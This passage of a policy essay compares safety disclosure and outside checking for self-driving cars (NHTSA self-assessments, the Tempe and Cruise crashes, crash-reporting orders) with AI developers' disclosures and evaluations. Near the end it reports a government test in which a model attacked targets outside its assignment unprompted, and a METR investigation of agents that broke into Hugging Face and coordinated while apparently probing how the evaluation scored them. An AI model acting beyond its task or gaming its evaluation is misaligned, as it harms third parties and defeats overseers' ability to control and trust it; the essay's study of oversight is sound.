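A self-assessment also becomes less informative as it ages. A detailed account of a test program from 2018 reveals little about software released in 2025. NHTSA accepts this in principle, writing in its 2025 filing that how often a company publishes should reflect how the company and its system develop. Yet in the same filing, NHTSA stated that it was not aware of any company that had updated its self-assessment, and knew of only two that had added an appendix on subjects outside ADS 2.0.

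The companies' own publications contradict this. Aurora announced its first self-assessment in April 2019 (Aurora, 2019) and later announced an updated one along with a new board of outside safety advisers. In December 2022, almost two years before NHTSA compiled the figures for its filing, Aurora released what it called its third edition (Aurora, 2022). Waymo had replaced its October 2017 report with a new one in September 2020, and VentureBeat's *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months* reported that the company had released a report every year.

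Uber is another counterexample. The NTSB dates Uber's first self-assessment to November 2, 2018, less than eight months after the crash. Uber filed an update with NHTSA in August 2020, according to Laing's *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (2020). Nat Beuse, a former NHTSA official by then in charge of safety at Uber's self-driving division, said Uber was among a handful of companies that had updated their disclosures (The Truth About Cars, *Slammed by the NTSB, Uber Now Promises to Make Autonomous Test Data*, 2020).

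NHTSA's statement is therefore wrong about the industry, although it may accurately reflect what the agency knew. The agency might have counted Uber's update as one of the two appendices, but that could not explain a third edition of Aurora's whole report.

A more likely explanation is that nobody at the agency was looking for new versions. NHTSA's index consists of links, and a company can replace the document at a link without anyone having to change the index. A June 2019 NHTSA presentation, kept online by the federal standards institute NIST, gives a link to Aurora's self-assessment with no date or edition number, so Aurora could use the same link for a new version. NHTSA also spends very little time on the documents. It estimated that staff would need less than an hour to read each new self-assessment and two minutes to post the link, at a total cost of $256.24 a year.

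If a company replaces a document without keeping the old version online, readers cannot compare the two and notice that a safeguard or a stated goal has disappeared.

Motional, a robotaxi developer, left its first self-assessment, Motional (2021), online with a notice that its safety practices may have changed since it wrote the document and that it expected to publish an update. It published the new edition, Motional (2026), five years after the first. Until then, readers could not tell which parts, if any, were out of date.

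An updated assessment may also disclose no more than the earlier version. In its 2020 update, Uber promised to make more safety information public, but a promise to publish data should not count as the highest level of disclosure until the data appear. That December, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora.

Companies have updated their assessments more than NHTSA believed, but the updates come from a few committed companies. At least 37 companies have published an assessment, and at least four of them (Waymo, Uber, Aurora and Motional) have published more than one edition. The true number may be higher, since new editions are easy to miss.

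### Scoring the AI companies

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies on their White House AI commitments, but no comparable study has scored every vehicle self-assessment. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company one point or none on each indicator. Two of them scored each case independently, with a source and a quotation for every decision. The two agreed 75.6 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

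The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. OpenAI scored highest, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.

The overall average varies both between and within versions of the study. The published conference paper gives 54 percent in its abstract and 53.3 percent in its results section, while its individual company scores average 52.5 percent. The abstract of the preprint by Wang and colleagues gives 52 percent. The 54 percent in the published abstract is the figure to cite, but the differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

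The average for the security of model weights is also inconsistent, at 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. Here only the lower figure can be right. The commitment has three indicators, eleven companies scored zero, and the three best scored two points each. The remaining two companies must have scored one point each, for a total of 8 out of 48 possible points, or 17 percent.

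The method treats silence as failure on every commitment, not just on the security of model weights. Yet only one of the eight is about public reporting, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven without publishing anything and still scored zero on them. The scores therefore understate, by an unknown amount, how well companies kept their word, but they are a much fairer measure of disclosure, where silence is a failure. By the same rule, the 32 vehicle developers on NHTSA's list that had published nothing would score zero on all twelve elements.

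Wang and colleagues note that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on model weight security. Anthropic disclosed that it had a program against insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described how they controlled access. Wang and colleagues concede that security might justify some silence, since a detailed account of the defenses could help a thief, but other companies could presumably disclose as much as these did without much added danger.

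The scoring is generous in other places. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, largely because companies that don't make such models received the points automatically. The average among the eight companies that do was 84 percent. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

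A company can also get a high score with shallow disclosure. One indicator, for example, covers whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. The researchers looked for evidence that the company had named such a team and given it adequate resources or the authority to act. That standard corresponds to "process described". OpenAI's 83 percent means that it satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, not that it published 83 percent of the evidence a reader would want.

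All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not get the point for reporting limitations. The self-driving companies whose self-assessments read like brochures had the same incentive to describe what works and omit the rest.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an academic scorecard, measures transparency more broadly. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, since the new edition had different indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after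 release.

IBM scored 95 on that index, far above any other company, while xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14. But IBM scored only 53 percent on the White House commitments, and METR does not count it among the companies with a framework for severe risks. A company can be very open about how it builds a model and still say little about the dangers the Seoul commitments cover. "Transparency" is therefore too broad a term for the comparison with vehicles unless it specifies what the company discloses.

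The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closer to covering those dangers, but it grades a company's conduct together with its disclosures, so a low grade could mean that the company has poor safety practices, publishes little about them, or both. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+.

### A system card on the ladder

System cards often go further than vehicle self-assessments in reporting results. For example, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a test of whether Opus 4, the larger model, could help someone acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic asked two groups of people to write a plan for acquiring one. One group had only the internet, and the other could also use a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Experts then graded the plans.

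The group with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic compared this ratio with the level of assistance it would consider a serious increase in risk and concluded that the result was too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, which it then put in place. This part of the card reaches "result reported against a threshold", two rungs above the validation sections of Apple's self-assessment and Waymo's first one.

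Anthropic set the threshold itself, and applying it took judgment. It also did not release the plans, because a good one would be dangerous. Releasing data is the highest level of disclosure because it gives outsiders the most to test, but for some AI risks a responsible company will withhold the data. Vehicle developers can rarely argue that releasing their mileage and crash data would be dangerous.

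System cards also partly avoid the problem of outdated documents, because each one covers a particular model. A self-assessment isn't tied to a software release, so Motional's 2021 document could stay online for years while the company's cars changed.

Vehicle developers, however, disclose more about how their systems perform after release. An AI system card mostly reports tests the developer ran before release, whereas Waymo's data hub reports crashes on the road and the miles needed to calculate a crash rate. AI developers publish nothing as systematic about the harm their models cause in use, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index found some of their largest disclosure gaps in this area.

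## Who checked the claims

A self-assessment without test results could still be useful if someone outside the company had confirmed what it describes. People use "checking" for four kinds of outside involvement: receiving a claim, reading it, evaluating it and testing it. Suppose a company writes that a camera monitors its test drivers. An agency that receives the document has a record of the claim, and an official who reads the document learns about the camera. Evaluating the claim means judging whether a camera is an adequate safeguard, and asking for something better if it isn't. Testing it means examining the footage or the car to find out whether the safeguard works.

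Receiving and reading a document doesn't make its claims more reliable. Evaluating it can reveal a weak plan, but the evaluator still has to trust the company's description of its own conduct. Showing that the description is false requires testing.

### What NHTSA did

NHTSA does little with the self-assessments beyond reading them. Companies publish them on their own websites and can choose whether to send the agency a copy. NHTSA states in its 2025 filing that the scheme involves no submission of information to the agency, and that it neither reviews nor approves the documents.

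NHTSA budgets $256.24 a year for the scheme. That covers four staff hours at $64.06 each, one hour to read each document it expects to receive. It estimates that companies would spend 600 hours writing each document.

Evaluation would cost more, though not much for a federal agency. If an analyst at the same wage spent a 40-hour week on each of the 59 companies NHTSA counted in 2024, the work would take 2,360 hours a year, a little more than one full-time job, and cost about $151,000. A thorough review would need engineers with scarcer skills and probably more than a week per company. But NHTSA did not cite expense when it declined to evaluate the documents.

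NHTSA does not test the claims either. It tests whether vehicles comply with federal standards, and none of those standards covers the performance of an automated driving system.

Even a filing required by federal rules can contain a wrong claim, as a crash in Las Vegas showed. NTSB (2021) described the case in a letter about NHTSA's plans for regulating automated vehicles. Keolis, the operator of a driverless shuttle, wanted to import a vehicle without a steering wheel or other ordinary controls. To do so, it had to file a declaration with NHTSA, in which it stated that a trained attendant would always be in a position to take over. The shuttle had a minor crash on its first day, and the NTSB found that the attendant did not have easy access to the manual controller. A company writing a voluntary document for its own website has less reason to be careful than Keolis had.

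### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first fatal crash involving a test vehicle controlled by an automated driving system. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. One operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed.

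The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 350 feet away. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. By then it could not avoid her within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it to rely on the operator in such situations rather than brake hard merely to make an impact less severe. The operator had been looking down toward her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

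The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by deactivating the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without replacing their full capabilities. This broke no federal safety standard, because none required a minimum level of collision avoidance.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other two factors it listed were that Herzberg, whom it described as impaired, had crossed outside a crosswalk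 and that Arizona had not sufficiently overseen automated vehicle testing.

Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody to compensate for her lapses in attention.

Uber was testing on public roads at the time of the Tempe crash but had not yet published its first VSSA, and neither NHTSA nor Arizona had required one. The crash is therefore not a case of false claims in a VSSA going unnoticed.

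It is uncertain whether a mandatory self-assessment, checked by an evaluator, would have prevented the crash. If Uber had described its test program fully, an evaluator could have learned from the description that each car had only one operator, that Volvo's emergency braking was off, and that Uber's own system would not brake hard to reduce the force of a collision. But the evaluator would have had to inspect Uber's records to learn how little the company enforced its rules on phones and cameras.

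### Two recommendations and a refusal

The NTSB addressed two recommendations to NHTSA after its investigation. NTSB (2019) gives the wording in letters dated December 11, 2019:

- H-19-47 asks NHTSA to require companies that test, or intend to test, a developmental driving system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment to the agency.
- H-19-48 asks NHTSA to evaluate those reports continually and determine whether the plans include appropriate safeguards for testing, such as adequate monitoring of the operator's attention.

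NHTSA would have had to receive the self-assessments under NTSB recommendation H-19-47 and evaluate them under H-19-48. The NTSB did not ask it to test vehicles in either recommendation. The NTSB expected a uniform, minimal level of assessment that could help states with their own testing laws. It also urged Arizona to require each developer to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit.

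Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that NHTSA first responded by promising a careful review and pointing out that every vehicle on the road still required a fully attentive operator. That requirement had not prevented the crash, in which the operator had been streaming a television show. Jennifer Homendy, then an NTSB board member, said that NHTSA was failing to regulate properly.

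In its formal reply of March 6, 2020, NHTSA (2020) wrote that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information in the reports "from a safety perspective". It considered the voluntary approach the best and quickest way to achieve transparency and safety, and did not believe that requiring reports would be appropriate at that time. It promised to reconsider both recommendations once there was more understanding and consensus. NHTSA asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable, but by February 2021 the NTSB had classified it as unacceptable.

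NHTSA gave a different reason for keeping AV TEST voluntary. The initiative, which began in 2020, collected information about where companies were testing automated vehicles. FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory* describes an exchange between NHTSA and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, a group of truck drivers. NHTSA told the association that mandatory reporting was outside the scope it had set for the project, as was collecting information to evaluate safety. The association's spokesman called the response confusing, because NHTSA had the authority to require safety data.

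### Requiring a report without grading it

NHTSA was right that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate driving systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) reports that experts still disagree about the evaluation criteria for automated vehicle technologies and about their safety benefits. Without agreed criteria, two competent evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same system, and a federal finding that a system is safe could give the public false confidence. This is a good reason for NHTSA not to declare some driving systems safe and others unsafe.

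It is a poor reason not to require reports, because the public would have gained something even if NHTSA had collected them without grading them. The companies that stayed silent would have had to produce a document. NHTSA could have specified which questions every company had to answer, making the answers easier to compare. Companies would also have had more reason to be truthful, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

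The reports could also have helped develop the missing criteria, because it is hard to agree on how to evaluate safety information without first seeing much of it. NHTSA made a similar argument for its own program in January 2025, writing that information from participants could help develop future safety standards.

A requirement without criteria would have let a company comply with a document as thin as Apple's. Company lawyers might have removed any detail that could later prove false, and the public might have mistaken a filed report for an approved one. But NHTSA raised none of these objections in its letter, and it could have addressed the first by specifying what a report must contain.

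The lack of consensus is also only a partial answer to H-19-48. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to evaluate the safeguards companies use during testing, which is easier than evaluating how well a system drives. An official can ask whether one person can watch an uneventful road for hours, or how often a supervisor checks the cameras, without an agreed measure of driving software. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and started monitoring operators' attention in real time. The NTSB found that these changes began to address the failures that contributed to Herzberg's death. NHTSA could have asked every other developer whether it took similar precautions.

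NHTSA also looked for consensus among the companies it would have regulated. They would face no requirement as long as they disagreed, so the policy gave them no reason to agree.

Homendy, by then chair of the NTSB, raised the matter again when NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the self-assessment scheme in October 2024. According to NHTSA's filing, she supported the renewal but wrote that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient" and pointed to both recommendations.

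NHTSA now gave a different main reason for refusing. It replied that the renewal concerned ADS 2.0, which keeps self-assessments voluntary, and that self-assessments are not subject to federal approval. It added that it was still researching how to evaluate automated vehicles. NHTSA was right about the procedure, since an agency cannot create a new legal duty by renewing its estimate of paperwork. But its answer to the recommendations was circular, because it justified keeping the scheme voluntary by citing guidance it had written itself.

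Both recommendations appear to remain open almost seven years after the NTSB adopted them. In August 2026, an NTSB page listed no closing date for either, though it gave closing dates for others from the Tempe investigation. In April 2024, for example, the NTSB closed its recommendation that Uber complete a safety management system.

### AV STEP

In January 2025, while declining to evaluate self-assessments, NHTSA proposed a program under which it would evaluate much more detailed evidence, the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). Joining would have been voluntary, but participants would have had to meet binding conditions.

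Under NHTSA's proposal, an applicant would have explained how its vehicles obey traffic laws, what they do when the driving system fails, and how they interact with passengers and other road users. It would also have submitted an assessment of its safety case by an independent organization with relevant expertise. NHTSA would have reviewed the application, asked for more information if necessary, and set terms for participation. Step 1 was for vehicles with trained staff who supervise the system and intervene, as Uber's operator was supposed to do in Tempe. Step 2 was for vehicles that drive without such supervision.

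Once admitted, a company would have had to report periodically and after certain events, and NHTSA planned to publish much of this information. The agency could have suspended or removed a company that did not report fully.

AV STEP would also have let NHTSA evaluate companies before the whole industry agreed on criteria. For some subjects, each applicant could have proposed its own measure or threshold and explained why it was relevant to safety. The independent assessment would have informed the proposal, and NHTSA would have considered the proposal's value. This would have made companies harder to compare, but NHTSA would at least have known what each company considered good enough.

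| Scheme | Did NHTSA receive the document? | Would anyone evaluate it? | Would NHTSA test the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessments under ADS 2.0 | Only if the company sent a copy | Not at the federal level | No |
| NTSB's recommendations | Yes, from every company testing on public roads | NHTSA | No |
| AV STEP as proposed | Yes, from companies that chose to join | An independent assessor and NHTSA | No |

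The assessor would not have been fully independent, because the applicant was responsible for obtaining the assessment and could have looked for a sympathetic assessor. NHTSA planned to require disclosures about the assessment's reliability and credibility, which would have made a poor choice of assessor easier to notice.

AV STEP would have most benefited companies whose vehicles, such as robotaxis without steering wheels, do not meet federal standards. It would have given them a route to an exemption designed for automated vehicles. A company using ordinary certified cars needed no exemption, so it would mainly have gained a chance to demonstrate openness and responsible practices. A self-assessment already offered a similar chance for much less work.

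Potential participants noticed this imbalance. In its comments on the proposal, Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), a group representing carmakers, suggested that NHTSA could encourage participation by exempting participants from differing state and local rules. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the group's warning that the reporting burdens would probably outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. Other commenters questioned the independent assessor, which NHTSA considered essential to the program. The National Safety Council, a safety advocacy group, wanted the program to be mandatory.

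NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. In the official summary, it attributes the decision to its reevaluation of the proposal, the comments, and progress on other initiatives. Crowell & Moring explain that NHTSA had intended to oversee a large volume of automated driving but concluded from the comments that few companies would take part. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) adds that NHTSA thought its newer initiatives, including a larger exemption program, would better meet its objectives.

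The prediction of low participation is plausible, but nobody tested it. Companies that oppose a reporting requirement have an interest in saying they would not volunteer for it. NHTSA could have reduced the reporting or offered more in return. Instead, it made exemptions, which had been AV STEP's most valuable benefit, easier to obtain outside the program.

NHTSA does evaluate the companies that apply for those exemptions. For commercial vehicles, it now plans to start with exemption terms that suit the vehicle's current abilities, and change them as the technology develops or safety problems arise. It has also granted exemptions for research and demonstrations, covering more than 460 imported automated vehicles from over 40 applicants between 2016 and 2025. Companies will evidently submit to federal review when they need something only the regulator can give. But the exemption process doesn't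 check the claims of a company that puts new driving software in a certified car, as Uber did.

### Outside evaluators in AI

Some AI developers have let outsiders test the system itself, which nobody did under the self-assessment scheme. The value of such a test depends on who chooses the evaluator, who controls the evaluator's access, and who may publish the results. The Tempe investigation sets a demanding standard. Congress charged the NTSB with investigating significant transportation accidents, so Uber did not choose its investigator. The NTSB can compel companies to provide evidence, and it published findings that criticized Uber, Arizona and NHTSA.

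Government testing of AI models before release meets part of that standard. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of an unreleased version of an OpenAI model. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent.

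The institute is a government body, so OpenAI cannot replace it with a more lenient one. But OpenAI decides whether to provide an unreleased model, because no British law requires it to. The institute also ran the test with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, which needed the company's cooperation. The institute learned more about the model's behavior this way than it could have by testing the public version, but the percentages do not describe what ordinary users encounter.

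The institute published this unfavorable result on September 28, 2026, which was 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. It may have told OpenAI the result much earlier, but the public could not consider it before the release.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is closer to a crash investigation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

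Investigators need a developer's internal records to study its agents' reasoning in this way. METR, unlike the NTSB, has no legal power to demand them, so a developer could prevent such an investigation after a similar incident by refusing to cooperate. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR, which suggests that the two organizations coordinated the timing, though not necessarily the content.

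In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which AI developers would embed outside evaluators in their companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Carmakers had complained about AV STEP's reporting burdens, whereas Anthropic volunteered for outside scrutiny. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors.

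Embedded evaluators could find problems that a review of documents would miss, such as the camera footage that Uber's supervisors rarely watched.

Access alone would not make the evaluators independent. If a company selects and can dismiss them, they have a reason to avoid offending it. If its employees decide which records they see, the evaluators can miss the kind of neglect that the NTSB found at Uber. If they need the company's permission to publish, the public may hear mostly about the evaluations that went well.

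In early October 2026, the pledges were less than four weeks old, too recent to judge by their results. Outsiders will be able to judge them once Anthropic and OpenAI have named their evaluators, disclosed what they may examine, and let them publish findings without company approval.

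## What compulsory reporting added

Since June 2021, developers of self-driving vehicles have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA, whether or not they have published a self-assessment. The same companies have therefore been subject to voluntary and binding disclosure schemes at the same time, which is the closest thing the field has to a controlled comparison. The comparison is imperfect because a self-assessment describes a company's general approach to safety, while a crash report describes a single event.

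### The Standing General Order

Before 2021, NHTSA had no regular way of learning about self-driving car crashes. It acknowledges that it heard of them ad hoc, from the media, police and other local bodies, or companies that chose to tell it. The Safety Act lets the agency order any person to file reports, and in June 2021 it used that power to issue the Standing General Order.

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Some make or operate automated driving systems, and others make level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system handed control back to a human just before impact.

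NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the crash-reporting rules in force since June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash within five days of learning that someone died or went to the hospital, that an airbag deployed, or that a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes involving these systems by the 15th of the following month. An allegation is enough to require a report, so a company must report a crash it knows of only from a lawsuit, even if it disputes the account.

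A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 rules are narrower than the original ones. In 2021, companies had to send a first report on the most serious crashes within one day and a fuller one within ten (NHTSA, 2021). NHTSA dropped the one-day report in 2025. A tow-away also no longer makes a crash reportable if the car had only driver assistance. Companies usually don't have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits a self-driving car and causes less than $1,000 of damage.

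NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file a report in months when they had no crashes. This saves paperwork, but a company filing an empty report at least stated that it knew of no crashes. Now, if a company files nothing, it may have had no crashes or may have failed to report one.

NHTSA made the changes because minor collisions had seldom led to any follow-up. That is sensible for an agency looking for defects, but some relevant crashes may no longer appear in the data, such as when a self-driving car brakes for no good reason and the car behind taps its bumper. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash in which another vehicle hits a stationary car, but it relies on more severe cases, consumer complaints and news reports to reveal such problems.

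*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 through June 2025 in which a level 4 or 5 system had been on, or about 370 a year. From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems, a rate of about 950 a year, and 787 involving level 2 systems. The two counts use slightly different definitions, but reported crashes evidently became more frequent even though the reporting rules had narrowed. Larger fleets probably explain the increase.

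### The same companies under both schemes

Tesla is the clearest example of the difference between the two schemes. It has no self-assessment on NHTSA's index, but it had to tell NHTSA about its robotaxis' crashes. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) could therefore report how many there had been, and that two had caused minor injuries.

More than half of the companies that NHTSA counted in 2024 had published no self-assessment, but every company named in the order has to report crashes. Some crashes may still go unreported. NHTSA looks for them by checking police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, so a minor crash that nobody else recorded would be hard to find.

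By NHTSA's estimates, the binding scheme takes companies less time than the voluntary one. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours. Its forecasts imply about 166 hours a year for each of the 67 companies it expects to report crashes of automated driving systems, or roughly 500 hours over three years. In the same period, it would expect a participating company to spend 600 hours on one voluntary self-assessment. The 500-hour figure is probably too high, because NHTSA assumed 5,425 crashes a year, more than five times the rate companies reported in late 2025.

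Crash reports also let outsiders reach conclusions that no self-assessment would support. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used them to compare self-driving cars with human drivers, and the institute reported the main finding in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The researchers first had to clean the data because human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, whereas the original order covered incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. The institute considers the reporting thresholds better matched since 2025, but the current order still covers damage under $1,000 when no other vehicle is involved, so that scrape would apparently still have to be reported.

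### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, GM's robotaxi subsidiary, left something important out of a compulsory report on a crash in San Francisco. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran into her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet while she was still underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

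Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA the next day but left out the dragging, which its employees already knew about. It also left the dragging out of its ten-day report. The footage it showed reporters ended before the car started moving again.

The day after the crash, Cruise also met with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for self-driving cars. The DMV said the footage it saw at the meeting did not include the dragging and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video at the meeting. The DMV received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

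Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to rely on the video to inform officials in their meetings, but internet problems interfered with playback and the employees did not explain what it showed. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

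| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California DMV, 2023 | Suspension of its permits for driverless testing and commercial service |
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA, 2024 | $1.5 million penalty, a corrective action plan and at least two years of additional reporting |
| US Department of Justice, 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement that deferred prosecution |

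The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of GM. The suspension was much more serious because it stopped Cruise's driverless service in its home city. Cruise halted its driverless cars in the rest of the country two days later.

The order required Cruise to give a federal agency a dated statement about this particular crash, which investigators could compare with the video. Cruise's report left out the dragging, and that omission was itself a violation, separate from anything the car had done.

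If Cruise had made the same omission in a VSSA, it would probably have faced few consequences. NHTSA does not ask companies to describe individual crashes in the document or to update it after one. A VSSA is not submitted to the agency, so prosecutors would have had no false federal report to base a case on. They might have argued that Cruise had misled customers or investors, but they would have needed to prove more than the omission.

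A self-assessment might even have presented the flaw in the software as a strength. ADS 2.0 gives stopping safely out of traffic as an example of a good response to a malfunction, and Cruise's car was trying to pull out of traffic when it dragged the woman. A company could truthfully write that its cars pull over after a collision, without knowing or mentioning that they might do so with a person underneath.

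Some of the consequences did not depend on the federal order. The DMV could suspend Cruise under the state's permit rules, and NHTSA could use its ordinary powers to oversee Cruise's recall of the software in 950 cars that November. The order led to the two federal penalties for what Cruise had left out of its reports.

### What crash reports leave out

Even complete and honest crash reports don't show which company's cars are safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so the agency cannot adjust the crash counts for either.

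Readers sometimes find the mileage elsewhere. TechSpot's *Tesla robotaxis already crashing in Austin* compared the 250,000 miles Tesla gave on its quarterly call with investors with the four crashes the company had reported by then, which comes to one crash per 62,500 miles. Tesla was required to report the crashes, but it chose to disclose the mileage and could stop doing so at any time.

When NHTSA renewed the order in 2026, commenters asked it to require companies to report mileage. NHTSA refused, saying the order is meant to give early warning of possible defects, not to compare companies. It can still ask for mileage during an investigation. This makes sense for NHTSA, but without mileage the public can easily misread the numbers.

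Companies can also claim confidentiality for the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the report's narrative of what happened. NHTSA withholds this information from the public until its chief counsel decides on the claim. According to TechSpot, the news site Electrek found that Tesla redacted its reports so heavily that readers could learn almost nothing about most of its crashes, while Waymo released more complete data.

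NHTSA does not have the reports independently verified. It rejected that suggestion in 2026 because verification would delay the reports, which are useful partly because they arrive quickly. But it investigates some of the crashes itself, so a company cannot count on its account going unchecked.

Automated vehicles can also behave dangerously without crashing. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) quotes a letter of July 8, 2026, in which NHTSA told developers that driverless vehicles were showing "a clear pattern" of interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. A car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything may cause a death, but its operator has no crash to report. NHTSA has also declined to require reports of near misses.

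The largest gap in crash reports is the company's own safety practices, which self-assessments were supposed to cover. A crash report doesn't cover how a company trains its test drivers, decides that software is ready or responds to warnings from its own staff. A report on the Tempe crash would have recorded that an Uber car hit a pedestrian, but not that supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage. Compulsory crash reports therefore can't replace a good self-assessment, and a regulator that wants both kinds of information has to require both.

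### California's permits and reports

California now requires a DMV permit to test self-driving vehicles with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to offer them to the public. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers.

For years, the best-known product of this system was the disengagement report. Companies testing in California had to tell the DMV each year how often a car had left autonomous mode because the technology failed or the test driver took over. Journalists often ranked companies by miles per disengagement. Companies also had to report, within ten days, any collision that caused damage, injury or death.

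The ranking depended on the drivers' caution as much as on the software's safety. Suppose two companies use identical software and each drives 50,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they take over 50 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until they see real danger, and they take over five times. The second company appears ten times better, at 10,000 miles per disengagement instead of 1,000, although it has taken more risks with the public. A company could also improve its figure by driving on easier roads. The reports covered only testing, so they left out cars already in commercial service, which were the furthest along in development.

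The California DMV abolished disengagement reports in rules it adopted in April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights". A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

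This removes the penalty for caution, but it gives companies more room for interpretation. If a driver takes over because the software misjudged where a pedestrian was going, a company might say that the software made a poor prediction but did not malfunction. Uber's system made that kind of error in Tempe. Companies had asked for the new measure, and the DMV will have to watch how they apply it.

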